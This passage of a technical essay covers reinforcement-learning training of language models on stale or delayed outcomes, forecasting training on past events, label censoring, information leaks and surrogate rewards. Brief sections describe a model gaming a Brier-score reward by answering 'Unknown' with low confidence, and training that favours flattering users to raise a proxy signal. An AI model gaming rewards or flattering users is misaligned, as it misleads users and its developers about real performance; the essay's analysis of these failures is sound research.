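Most experiments on stale data come from efforts to speed up training. In a synchronous system, every processor waits for the longest answer in a batch to finish before the next update. An asynchronous system keeps generating answers while the weights change, so some answers are out of date by the time training uses them. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used asynchronous training to cut the training time of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 41.0 to 14.8 hours. The model scored 42.2 per cent on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 42.0 per cent with synchronous training.

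They then varied the maximum staleness, counted in training steps, and compared ordinary PPO with a "decoupled" version. In ordinary PPO, clipping keeps the learner close to the old model that wrote the answers, which slows improvement. The decoupled version still uses that old model to compute the importance weights, but its clipping keeps the learner close to where it was just before the current step.

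| Maximum staleness (steps) | AIME24, ordinary PPO (%) | AIME24, decoupled PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | n/a |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, using data up to eight steps old lowered the score by at most one point. With no limit on the data's age, even the corrected run lost five of the roughly 13 points that training had added to the starting score of 29.3. Each setting was run only once, so small differences mean little. The score of 23.3, which is lower than the untrained model's, probably reflects an unstable run rather than a special problem at four steps.

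Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) went much further in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, storing every answer in a buffer and training on it 256 updates later, which resembles a fixed outcome delay. Ordinary GRPO lost 2.6 to 10.6 points of average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, depending on the model. Qwen3-4B lost the most, falling from 50.7 to 40.1 per cent. When the researchers removed clipping, training on stale data at first did much better than with clipping, sometimes as well as on fresh data, but then collapsed. They concluded that the stale answers still contained enough information and that clipping was discarding it. The tokens it removed were often ones where the model had been unsure how to continue, such as "First", "Thus" or "verify" at a turning point in the reasoning.

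Their method, M2PO, squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and removes the most extreme tokens until the average square is below a threshold. On a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced the share of discarded tokens from 1.22 to 0.06 per cent. M2PO on stale data beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models, and was half a point behind for the sixth. That comparison may understate the harm from staleness, because M2PO could be the better algorithm on fresh data too. The researchers also reported each run's best checkpoint on the test benchmarks, so the scores don't reflect any later decline. AReaL's decoupled method became unstable at this delay.

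Other results also indicate that a small part of the stale data causes most of the damage. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to tokens that appear in failed answers and that the new model already rarely produces. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16, although 80 to 95 per cent of tokens still passed the paper's test for being on-policy.

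The size of the updates matters as much as their number. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the model that generates answers fall behind for 8, 16 or 32 updates before refreshing it. For two Llama models, the largest stable step size was roughly inversely proportional to this interval. At a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, training was stable with an interval of 8 and collapsed with 16. This fits the bandit result that longer delays require smaller steps. The unstable runs of the larger Llama model often improved before they collapsed, so early progress doesn't prove that a setup can tolerate the delay.

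A developer who updated a model every four minutes during a 90-day wait would make 32,400 updates. If the same rule held for delays that long, the developer would need steps about a thousand times smaller than with an interval of 32. Such a delay is far outside the range Song and colleagues tested.

### From hours to model generations

All of these lags are short in calendar time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in AReaL took 14.8 hours to train for 250 steps, so eight steps took about half an hour. The largest model took 31.1 hours for 60 steps, so its limit of four steps was about two hours. The 256 updates in Zheng and colleagues' experiment equal 64 training steps, which would take just under four hours at the smaller model's speed. A quarterly business result takes more than 500 times as long as that. Cursor also wants to keep its data nearly on-policy, which is why its training loop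 takes about five hours.

The experiments compare versions of one model within a single training run, so they don't show what happens across model generations. Successive generations can differ in size, pretraining data and tools. If the new model splits text into different tokens, the developer can't compute token-by-token ratios of the two models' probabilities. To compute any importance weight, the developer must have recorded the old model's probabilities or kept a working copy of that model.

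With slow outcomes, the delay can also depend on the result. The convergence analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes that a sample's delay is roughly unrelated to its content, but in the customer example, the company learns of a cancellation on the day it happens and of a success only on day 90. If the company trained on the results it had after 30 days, all of them would be failures.

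#### Reusing an old model's logs

The closest evidence on reusing old logs comes from Sheng and colleagues, who saved every answer from a 1,000-step training run. They restarted from the same initial model and repeated the updates on the saved answers in their original order. In principle this should have reproduced the run exactly, but accuracy on a mathematics benchmark improved briefly and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance weights capped at 2 delayed the drop until about step 600.

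Plain imitation worked far better. The researchers trained the initial model to predict the saved answers, both right and wrong, without rewards. Its accuracy was within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's on average, depending on the benchmark. On a logic puzzle, training on answers from the last step alone reduced the gap to the original run's final performance from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters also learned from the logs of the original 1.7-billion-parameter model. On two mathematics benchmarks, it did about as well as when it learned from new answers by the finished larger model.

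This shows that skills can pass from one model to another through stored text, at least for mathematics and puzzles and within one model family. It doesn't solve the problem of late results, because the old model had learned those skills from immediate rewards, and imitation makes no use of later results. Imitation can also make a better model worse. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse order, accuracy rose from 57 to 70 per cent within 100 updates, then fell back to 57 as the model imitated earlier, weaker versions.

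A developer could wait for the results and imitate only the successes, but this still favours whatever the old model did most. Of the 505 customers in the log who stayed, only 55 had received calls. A new model that imitated those successes would call 11 per cent of customers instead of half, and retention would fall from 52.5 to 50.5 per cent.

### Which results carry over

A late result is still fully usable for training a newer model if the old model did not influence it. Suppose a model estimates in March that a central bank has a 60 per cent chance of cutting interest rates by June, and the bank does cut them. By then the developer has released two newer models. It gives the latest one the same question with only the information available in March, and this model answers 70 per cent. If the penalty is the squared error, the old forecast gets 0.16 and the new one 0.09. Training on the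 new forecast is on-policy because the current model produced it. No importance weights are needed, since the developer can score any forecast against the same event. This works only if the new model's training data does not reveal the bank's decision and the original forecast did not affect that decision. The forecasts in the loan example fail the second condition.

The results of a model's own choices apply only in part to its successor. Suppose the old model got 60 per cent of new customers to finish setting up their accounts, and offered the other 40 per cent a discount in the second week. Ninety days later, the company knows how well the discounts worked, but a new model now gets 95 per cent of customers to finish. Out of every 1,000 customers, 50 now fail to finish, instead of 400. Those 50 may also be harder to keep than the earlier 400, so the old success rate may not apply to them.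 The old results are useful to the extent that the new model still deals with similar customers and might offer them a discount.

Importance weights can correct for a different mix of choices, but they multiply across decisions just as they do across tokens. If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices in a customer's history, that history has a weight of 1,024. The company can keep the weights small by recording only broad choices, such as "call" or "email", but it then has to assume that the exact wording makes no difference. If the new model writes more persuasive emails, its retention would be higher than the 50 per cent in the log.

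Some outcomes of a model's choices establish facts that hold no matter which model made the choice. If an old model proposed a drug and a trial showed three years later that the drug works, newer models can learn this from the published results. But the trial is much weaker evidence about the drugs a newer model would propose, and outcome-based training would need to reward those proposals.

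## Training on past events whose outcomes are already known

Developers don't have to wait to score forecasts like the one about the central bank if the event is already over. They choose a date before the outcome, remove everything published after that date from the model's input, and ask for a forecast, which the training software can score immediately.

### Future-as-Label

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) splits forecasting and judging outcomes between two models that see different information. The predictor, which is the model being trained, reads news articles published up to a cutoff date and a yes-or-no question about an event that will resolve by a later date. It reasons in writing, then gives a probability that the event will happen. The resolver is a separate model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose weights stay fixed. It reads the later news and decides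 whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts, so the predictor can't earn a higher reward by persuading it. But the predictor can still learn the resolver's biases, for example if the resolver tends to answer "no" when there is little later coverage.

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened:

R = y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The predictor makes four forecasts for each question, and the advantage of each forecast is its reward minus the average of the four. The table shows this for four made-up forecasts.

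| Forecast | Reward if it happened | Advantage | Reward if it didn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.92 | +0.59 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −0.06 | −1.20 | +0.30 |
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.08 | −1.61 | −0.10 |
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.19 | −2.30 | −0.79 |

If this event happens, the 90 per cent forecast gets the best score even if 70 per cent was the right estimate. But if similar events happen 70 per cent of the time, the 70 per cent forecast has the highest average advantage, at +0.05. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if the true probability always gets the best average score.

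The standard form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would undo this property. The rewards in the table are more than three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The 90 per cent forecast would then have the highest average advantage. Turtel and colleagues leave out the division. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can shift the target in this way. In its experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right.

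Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The outcomes took from days to several weeks to resolve. One pass through the data in batches of 32 takes 160 updates. They tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, and the calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both.

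| Model, on Metaculus questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training lowered the Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 further questions that the researchers generated in the same way as the training data. It helped more than asking the same model seven times or using a model seven times larger.

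The untrained model did little better than always forecasting 50 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. The results were not compared with always forecasting the base rate, the share of such events that usually happen, so some of the gain from training could come from learning that share. The same group did make this comparison for company risks. There, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.224, the untrained model scored 0.238 and the trained model scored 0.198, so about a third of the improvement only brought the model level with the base rate.

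The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company describes Future-as-Label on its website as its core proprietary methodology and is developing a platform that turns clients' data into training environments. But the researchers have released the training data and the model's weights, so others can check the result. Training was entirely offline, with every question and outcome fixed before the first update. The experiment shows that a model can learn from slow outcomes in an archive, but it didn't test whether a model in use can keep learning from its own forecasts.

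### Related experiments

The group's earlier paper, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained a model with 14 billion parameters on prediction-market questions and news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. Other groups have since found similar gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 past questions. When Mantic's software had researched each question beforehand, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always predicting 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it about level with the best general models. Without that research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the model gained only three points.

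*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions that a model can't get right half the time by guessing, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. One model wrote about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and filtering left 52,183. The model being trained gave both an answer and its confidence in it. When the researchers rewarded only the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time, which safely avoided losing points. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4 per cent. The finished model, with 8 billion parameters, was competitive with much larger ones.

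In those three experiments, the researchers or their software collected the evidence before training. Ye and colleagues instead let the model search a news archive itself, and asked it about each event on several dates before the outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 used for questions with several possible answers. Training with only one date per event lowered it to 0.668. The extra dates helped early forecasts most, improving the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Asking on several dates gets more training out of each slow outcome, although the number of independent outcomes stays the same.

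Some claims in this field are stronger than the results support. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model, which also searches for its own evidence, beat four leading commercial models. Its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5. Both are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would get. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those that were nearly settled according to betting-market prices. Training improved calibration more clearly, reducing calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

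### The usable window

Two conditions limit which past events a developer can use. The forecast date must come after the model's knowledge cutoff, or the model may already know what happened next. The outcome must also arrive before training starts. Let W be the time between the cutoff and the start of training, and D the outcome delay. The forecast date then has to fall within the first W − D of the window. If the questions are spread evenly over the window, the usable share is

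1 − D/W

or zero if D is longer than W.

| Outcome delay | Window of 4 months | Window of 9 months | Window of 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 75% | 89% | 94% |
| 3 months | 25% | 67% | 82% |
| 6 months | 0% | 33% | 65% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 29% |

Researchers can get a long window by using an older model. Mantic's questions cover 17 months, from August 2024 to December 2025, and Ye and colleagues' questions cover seven months. A developer training its newest model has a shorter window. If Claude Fable 5.2's June cutoff means the end of the month, its window was at most about 132 days. At most 32 per cent of outcomes that took 90 days could have been usable, and none that took five months could have been.

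A new base model with a later cutoff restarts the window, because it may have read the answers to the old questions. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value for this reason as newer models come into use. A release that repackages an existing base model doesn't move the cutoff, so frequent releases don't by themselves shorten the window. But a developer that always trains within four months of the latest cutoff can never cleanly use an outcome that takes five months to resolve, even with decades of records.

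A looser rule would require only that the outcome come after the cutoff. A three-year drug trial that reported in September 2026 would qualify for a model with a June 2026 cutoff. But that model may have read about the trial's first 33 months, so it would be forecasting only three months ahead. The looser rule adds questions but doesn't make the model forecast further ahead than W.

Either rule is also hard to apply when the cutoff is uncertain. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff. But according to Chandak and colleagues, Qwen3 has no official cutoff, and the models most often output October 2023 or June 2024 when asked for one. Alibaba released the weights in April 2025, after all the forecast dates in the Future-as-Label training set. The untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests that it had memorized few of the test outcomes,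 but this is only indirect evidence about the training events. Ye and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only events from after their models' release.

Private records can be an exception. A bank could use loans from before the cutoff, because their outcomes don't normally appear in a model's pretraining text. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) similarly used completed patient records, with earlier notes as the input and later notes as the outcome. General knowledge can still give a model an unfair advantage. A model that has read about a recession can guess that borrowers defaulted on many loans made just before the recession.

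### Outcomes that haven't arrived yet

Statisticians call a case censored if its outcome wasn't known when they collected the data. Leaving out censored cases skews a training set towards quick outcomes, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a developer writes equal numbers of questions with delays of one, three, six and twelve months, for an average of 5.5 months. The developer spreads the questions' start dates evenly over a nine-month window and can use only those that resolve before it ends. Of the usable questions, 47 per cent have a delay of one month, 35 per cent three months and 18 per cent six months. None have a delay of twelve months, and the average delay is 2.6 months.

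Researchers also often choose short delays from the start. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) predicts events one month ahead and leaves longer delays to later work. Afifi and colleagues set their forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used longer delays in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, where they trained Qwen3-32B to predict whether risks that companies had disclosed to the US financial regulator would come true. Two of their published examples cover nearly eight months. To find enough such outcomes, they used filings from as early as January 2024, six months before the first forecast in Future-as-Label. Starting earlier makes it more likely that the model had already read some of the outcomes.

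*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how censoring affects a system that waits for real events. Every evening the system asks a model about events due to resolve the next day, saves the forecasts, and trains on them once the outcomes are known. The model can't have seen the answers, because they don't exist yet. Over five days, however, an average of 36 per cent of the questions had no outcome available at the scheduled time, because of late sources and postponed or cancelled events. The system discarded those questions, even though many answers might have arrived a day or two later. The paper lists handling these longer delays as an open problem.

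#### Mistaking "not yet" for "no"

Censoring can also distort the answers a model learns. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within a year, and 300 of the events do happen, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 150 have happened and 850 questions are still open. If the developer trains only on the settled questions, the model learns that such events always happen. If the developer counts the open questions as "no", the model learns that they happen 15 per cent of the time instead of 30. To get the right figure, the developer has to use only questions whose deadlines have passed, even when the events happened early.

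Online advertisers have dealt with this problem for years. Someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later, so recent clicks always look less successful than they are. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with purchases up to a month later by adding a second model that estimates the delay. If p is the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase, and F(e) is the share of eventual purchases that arrive within time e, then a click without a purchase so far still has a chance of

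p · (1 − F(e)) / (1 − p · F(e))

of leading to one. Suppose 20 per cent of clicks lead to a purchase, and half of those purchases arrive within a week. A click with no purchase after a week still has an 11 per cent chance. An advertiser who counted all such clicks as failures would estimate a success rate of 10 per cent instead of 20.

Later work tried to correct the labels without giving up fresh data. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the two usual approaches as waiting a long time for each label, or counting every click as a failure at first and adding a success if a purchase follows. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) compares five training objectives, including some that correct for false failures. All such corrections need some knowledge of the delays. An advertiser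 can learn F within a few months because most purchases arrive in that time. If an outcome takes longer than the whole window, a developer has no completed cases from that window and must take F from older records or assume it.

Even after the deadline, a missing report doesn't always mean nothing happened. In the company-risk data, a risk counts as not having come true if no later filing within the period discloses it, so a company that hides a problem gets the same label as one that never had it.

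### Information leaks

The outcome of a past event can leak to a model through its earlier training, the wording of the question or search results. These leaks make the model look better at forecasting than it is, and training on questions with leaked outcomes rewards it for finding the answer instead of predicting it.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to measure leaks through the weights. It defines leakage as the average amount by which a test on past events understates the error a model would make using only legitimate information. Nobody can observe that error for events before the training cutoff, so the method uses the time between each question's resolution and the cutoff, and a separate measure of difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast at the time. If a model does much better on questions that resolved just before its cutoff than on equally hard ones that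 resolved just after, it has probably memorized the answers.

Questions often leak the answer when another model writes them from articles that report the outcome. In Chandak and colleagues' data, over 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to rely on hints that were missing from the test. Once the researchers removed the leaks, training improved the model. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all their filters gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that training directly on unfiltered questions lowers performance.

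Search engines leak information from after a cutoff date even when the user filters results by that date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this on two search engines, using nearly 400 past questions for each.

| Search engine | Questions with major later information | Questions with the answer revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 71% | 41% |
| DuckDuckGo | 81% | 55% |

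The forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.24 when given leak-free pages from the Google searches, and 0.10 when given pages that revealed the answer or strongly hinted at it. That difference is twice the improvement from training in Future-as-Label, so the effect of a modest number of leaks could be mistaken for real progress.

Some of these leaks come from publishers updating old pages or showing links to newer stories beside them. Others come from the ranking of the search results, which can reveal something about later events even when every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became linked to it in 2023.

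Chandak and colleagues and Ye and colleagues avoided search engines and used static monthly snapshots of news sites. Afifi and colleagues kept live search but blocked prediction-market sites, removed results with late dates, and had another model check each remaining page for hints of the outcome. Strict filtering can also leave a model with outdated information. In one example from Afifi and colleagues, the trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and its searches returned mostly old material, so it reasoned as if the 2024 US election were still to come. It answered 20 per cent, the meeting didn't take place, and the forecast got a very good Brier score of 0.04. Rewarding that outcome would have reinforced reasoning that was two years out of date. Xu et al.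 (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards based on a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalises the result.

### Models with an early cutoff

A developer could also lengthen the window by training a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and builds each model's instruction data from documents of the same year so that later knowledge can't enter at that stage. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2013 has a window of 13 years to the end of 2026. By the formula above, 77 per cent of three-year outcomes would be usable, compared with none for a recent model.

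However, these models are small. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, while Future-as-Label used a model with 32 billion parameters. A company that wanted a leading model with a 2013 cutoff would have to pay for a second pretraining run, using only text that existed then. It would also have to transfer the old model's lessons to its current model, and some of those lessons would be out of date.

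How much an early cutoff matters depends on the task. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used models trained only on text available at each date to predict next-day stock returns from news. The investment results were about as good as those from leading ordinary models, so the paper concluded that knowledge of the future had given the ordinary models only a modest advantage. DatedGPT's developers ran a similar test on 61,000 news headlines and found that knowledge of the future gave a statistically significant advantage. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of its date-restricted models as a conservative lower bound on what is predictable. Neither stock-market test is much evidence about slow outcomes, because a model is less likely to remember one day's return on one stock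 than the result of a major drug trial.

### Actions that nobody took

Turtel and colleagues apply their method to outcomes they describe as "independent of the model", such as elections and court decisions. Actions are different because they change what happens next. If a company charged $50 for a product and sales were poor, it can use its records to score a model's forecast of those sales, but not a model's suggestion to charge $40, because nobody knows how many people would have bought the product at that price.

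Accurate forecasts don't solve this problem. In the earlier customer example, 70 per cent of customers who finish setting up their accounts stay for 90 days, and 30 per cent of the others do. Suppose the company's staff had phoned everyone who finished and emailed everyone else, and neither the calls nor the emails affected retention. Recorded retention would still be 70 per cent after calls and 30 per cent after emails. A model trained on those records could forecast retention correctly for both groups and still wrongly recommend calling everyone.

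The comparison would be fair if the staff had chosen between calls and emails at random, as in a clinical trial. A developer could then use the old records to estimate how well each method works on average, and reward a model for choosing the better one. But this works only for actions that people have already tried often enough. If the model proposes a new kind of email or an untested drug, someone has to try it and wait for the result.

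## Rewarding an early signal in place of the outcome

When a model proposes an action that nobody has tried, its developer can wait for the result or reward an early signal of success. Waiting gives an accurate reward, but when outcomes are slow, the developer can correct the model only a few times a year. An early signal arrives within hours or days, but training then makes the model better at producing that signal, whether or not the outcome improves. The developer can also wait for a somewhat later signal, since one from the end of the first month usually predicts a one-year outcome better than one from the first day.

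The risk is easier to judge if the developer has measured how well the signal predicts the outcome. A signal with a measured link to the outcome is called a surrogate. In cancer trials, for example, doctors often use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

### The surrogate index

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. They developed the method for questions such as whether smaller school classes raise adult earnings. It needs old records that contain both people's early signals and their final outcomes. It also needs a trial of the new action that has recorded early signals, but not yet final outcomes, for people who received it and people who didn't.

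The researcher first uses the old records to estimate

m(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the late outcome, S the early signals and X anything known about the person beforehand, such as age. This average outcome for people with signals s and background x is the surrogate index. The researcher then calculates the index for everyone in the trial. The estimated effect of the action is the average index of those who received it minus the average index of those who didn't.

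Suppose the old records show that each extra point on a mathematics test goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If a trial of smaller classes raises mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points. In outcome-based training, the index can replace R in the weight update, so the developer can reward an answer as soon as its early signals have been measured.

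The method depends on two main assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** the action affects the outcome only through the signals. If smaller classes also improve social skills that the tests don't measure, and those skills help pupils finish school, the index misses part of the effect.
- **Comparability:** the link between signals and outcome in the old records still holds for the people in the trial. It fails if, for example, schools have since made it easier to graduate with low scores.

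The comparison within the trial must also be fair, which random assignment ensures. A researcher can't test surrogacy or comparability with these two data sets alone, because neither records the action, the signals and the late outcome for the same person.

#### A test against nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments, using the relationship between early and late results among 13,725 people in three other places.

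The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the early effect on employment will last.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect assumed to last (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find, and the large early gains faded. Someone who assumed the effect of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated the programme's effect almost twofold. The index came within 0.3 points of the true effect with the same data, but with only one quarter of data, its estimate was less than a fifth of the true effect.

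The nine-year results also let the researchers test the assumptions. Among people with the same first-quarter record and background, employment over the nine years was still 5.2 points higher for those in the programme, so signals from a single quarter clearly failed the surrogacy test. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed its test even with six quarters. Employment over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record, although this made the estimate only slightly less accurate.

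Much of the apparent precision comes from the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain. Researchers who didn't already have the nine-year results could not have known directly that six quarters were enough and one was not.

Six quarters is also a long time in AI development. If Anthropic kept up its recent pace of one release every 31 days, it would ship about 18 models in that time, compared with 106 in nine years.

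### Value functions

Reinforcement learning's version of the surrogate index is the value function V(s), which estimates the average reward still to come from situation s. In a chess program, it estimates the chance of winning from the current position, so a bad move can lower the estimate long before the program loses the game. PPO normally trains a value function alongside the policy, while GRPO doesn't use one.

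A value function turns each step into an immediate signal:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and r is any reward received in between. In the customer example, 70 per cent of customers who finish setting up their accounts stay for 90 days, and 30 per cent of the others do. If the company calls half its customers and emails the rest, the average new customer has a value of 0.525. Finishing the setup gives a signal of 0.70 − 0.525 = +0.175, and not finishing gives 0.30 − 0.525 = −0.225. Because 62.5 per cent of customers finish after a call and 50 per cent after an email, calls have an average signal of +0.025 and emails −0.025. The training software can therefore favour calls on the first day.

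The value function can also learn in stages. In temporal-difference learning, the software adjusts V(s) by a small fraction of δ, so each estimate moves towards the next one. The company could use its day-30 estimates to correct its first-day estimates, and its day-60 estimates to correct its day-30 estimates. If something changes in the first month, the first-day estimate can start to adjust after 30 days instead of 90. But an error in a later estimate also spreads to the earlier ones, and only completed 90-day cases can correct the day-60 estimates.

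The two assumptions behind the surrogate index apply here too. The situation s has to include everything about earlier actions that still affects the outcome. If a call annoys customers who nonetheless finish the setup, "finished" is too coarse a description. The value must also be accurate for the current model. If the old model offered discounts to customers who hadn't finished and the new one doesn't, their chance of staying may be lower than 30 per cent. In mathematics training, the software can keep updating the value function with fresh results, but for a 90-day outcome, the latest results come from customers who joined three months ago, often under an older model.

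### When a better signal means a worse outcome

Suppose a developer wants users to return to its chatbot next month and rewards the model for pleasing them today. In the old records, 60 per cent of pleased users and 20 per cent of displeased users returned. The old model pleased 70 per cent of its users, so 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 per cent returned. A new model pleases 80 per cent, so the index predicts that 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 per cent will return.

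If the new model pleases more people by flattering them, some will act on bad advice and lose trust in it. The table assumes that only 50 per cent of pleased users then return. It also shows a case in which the new model really is better, but a rival's launch makes pleased users of both models less likely to return.

| Case | Users pleased | Pleased users who return | Displeased users who return | All users who return |
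|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| New model, as predicted | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| New model, using flattery | 80% | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| Old model, after a rival's launch | 70% | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| New model without flattery, after the launch | 80% | 50% | 20% | 44% |

Flattery violates the surrogacy assumption, because a pleased user's chance of returning now depends on which model pleased them. The index predicts a gain of 4 points when the true effect is a loss of 4, so training rewards the worse model. The rival violates only the comparability assumption, so the index predicts too many returns for both models but still ranks the better one higher, with a predicted gain of 4 points and a true gain of 3. The ranking would be wrong only if pleased users became less likely to return than displeased ones.

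A small side effect is enough to cancel the benefit of the better signal. If fewer than 55 per cent of the new model's pleased users come back, its return rate falls below 48 per cent.

Training is also more likely than an ordinary trial to produce such a failure, because reinforcement learning does something close to trying thousands of variants and keeping whichever earns the most reward. The staff of a job-training programme don't search through variants this way for the best six-quarter record. If flattery pleases users more easily than good advice does, training will favour flattery. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

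#### Clicks and purchases

Online advertising and recommendation systems have the same problem. Athey and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which experimenters at technology companies put measuring long-term effects at the top of their list of challenges, since most of the industry's experiments last two weeks or less.

Rewarding clicks can favor "clickbait", an advertisement that attracts clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Some made-up numbers show how a second signal helps. Suppose 200 people click on an informative advertisement. Half of them stay on the website for more than a minute, and 20 of these 100 people buy something. Nobody who leaves sooner buys anything. A clickbait advertisement then gets 400 clicks, but still only 100 people stay and 20 buy. An index based on clicks alone predicts 40 purchases, because one in ten clicks on the informative advertisement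 led to a purchase. An index that also uses the time on the website correctly predicts 20.

Time spent on the website is a better signal than a click because people have already seen what the advertisement leads to, whereas they click based only on what they expect. But a slow or confusing website also keeps people there longer, so a system that can change the website might increase the time they spend there without increasing sales.

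In the earlier example of book recommendations, downloads would likewise stop predicting what people read if the system persuaded them to download books they don't want.

### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor's code editor gives its developer early signals from real work. The company first trained on them with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, its average reward is

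0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers would have accepted roughly as many suggestions as before while seeing a fifth fewer.

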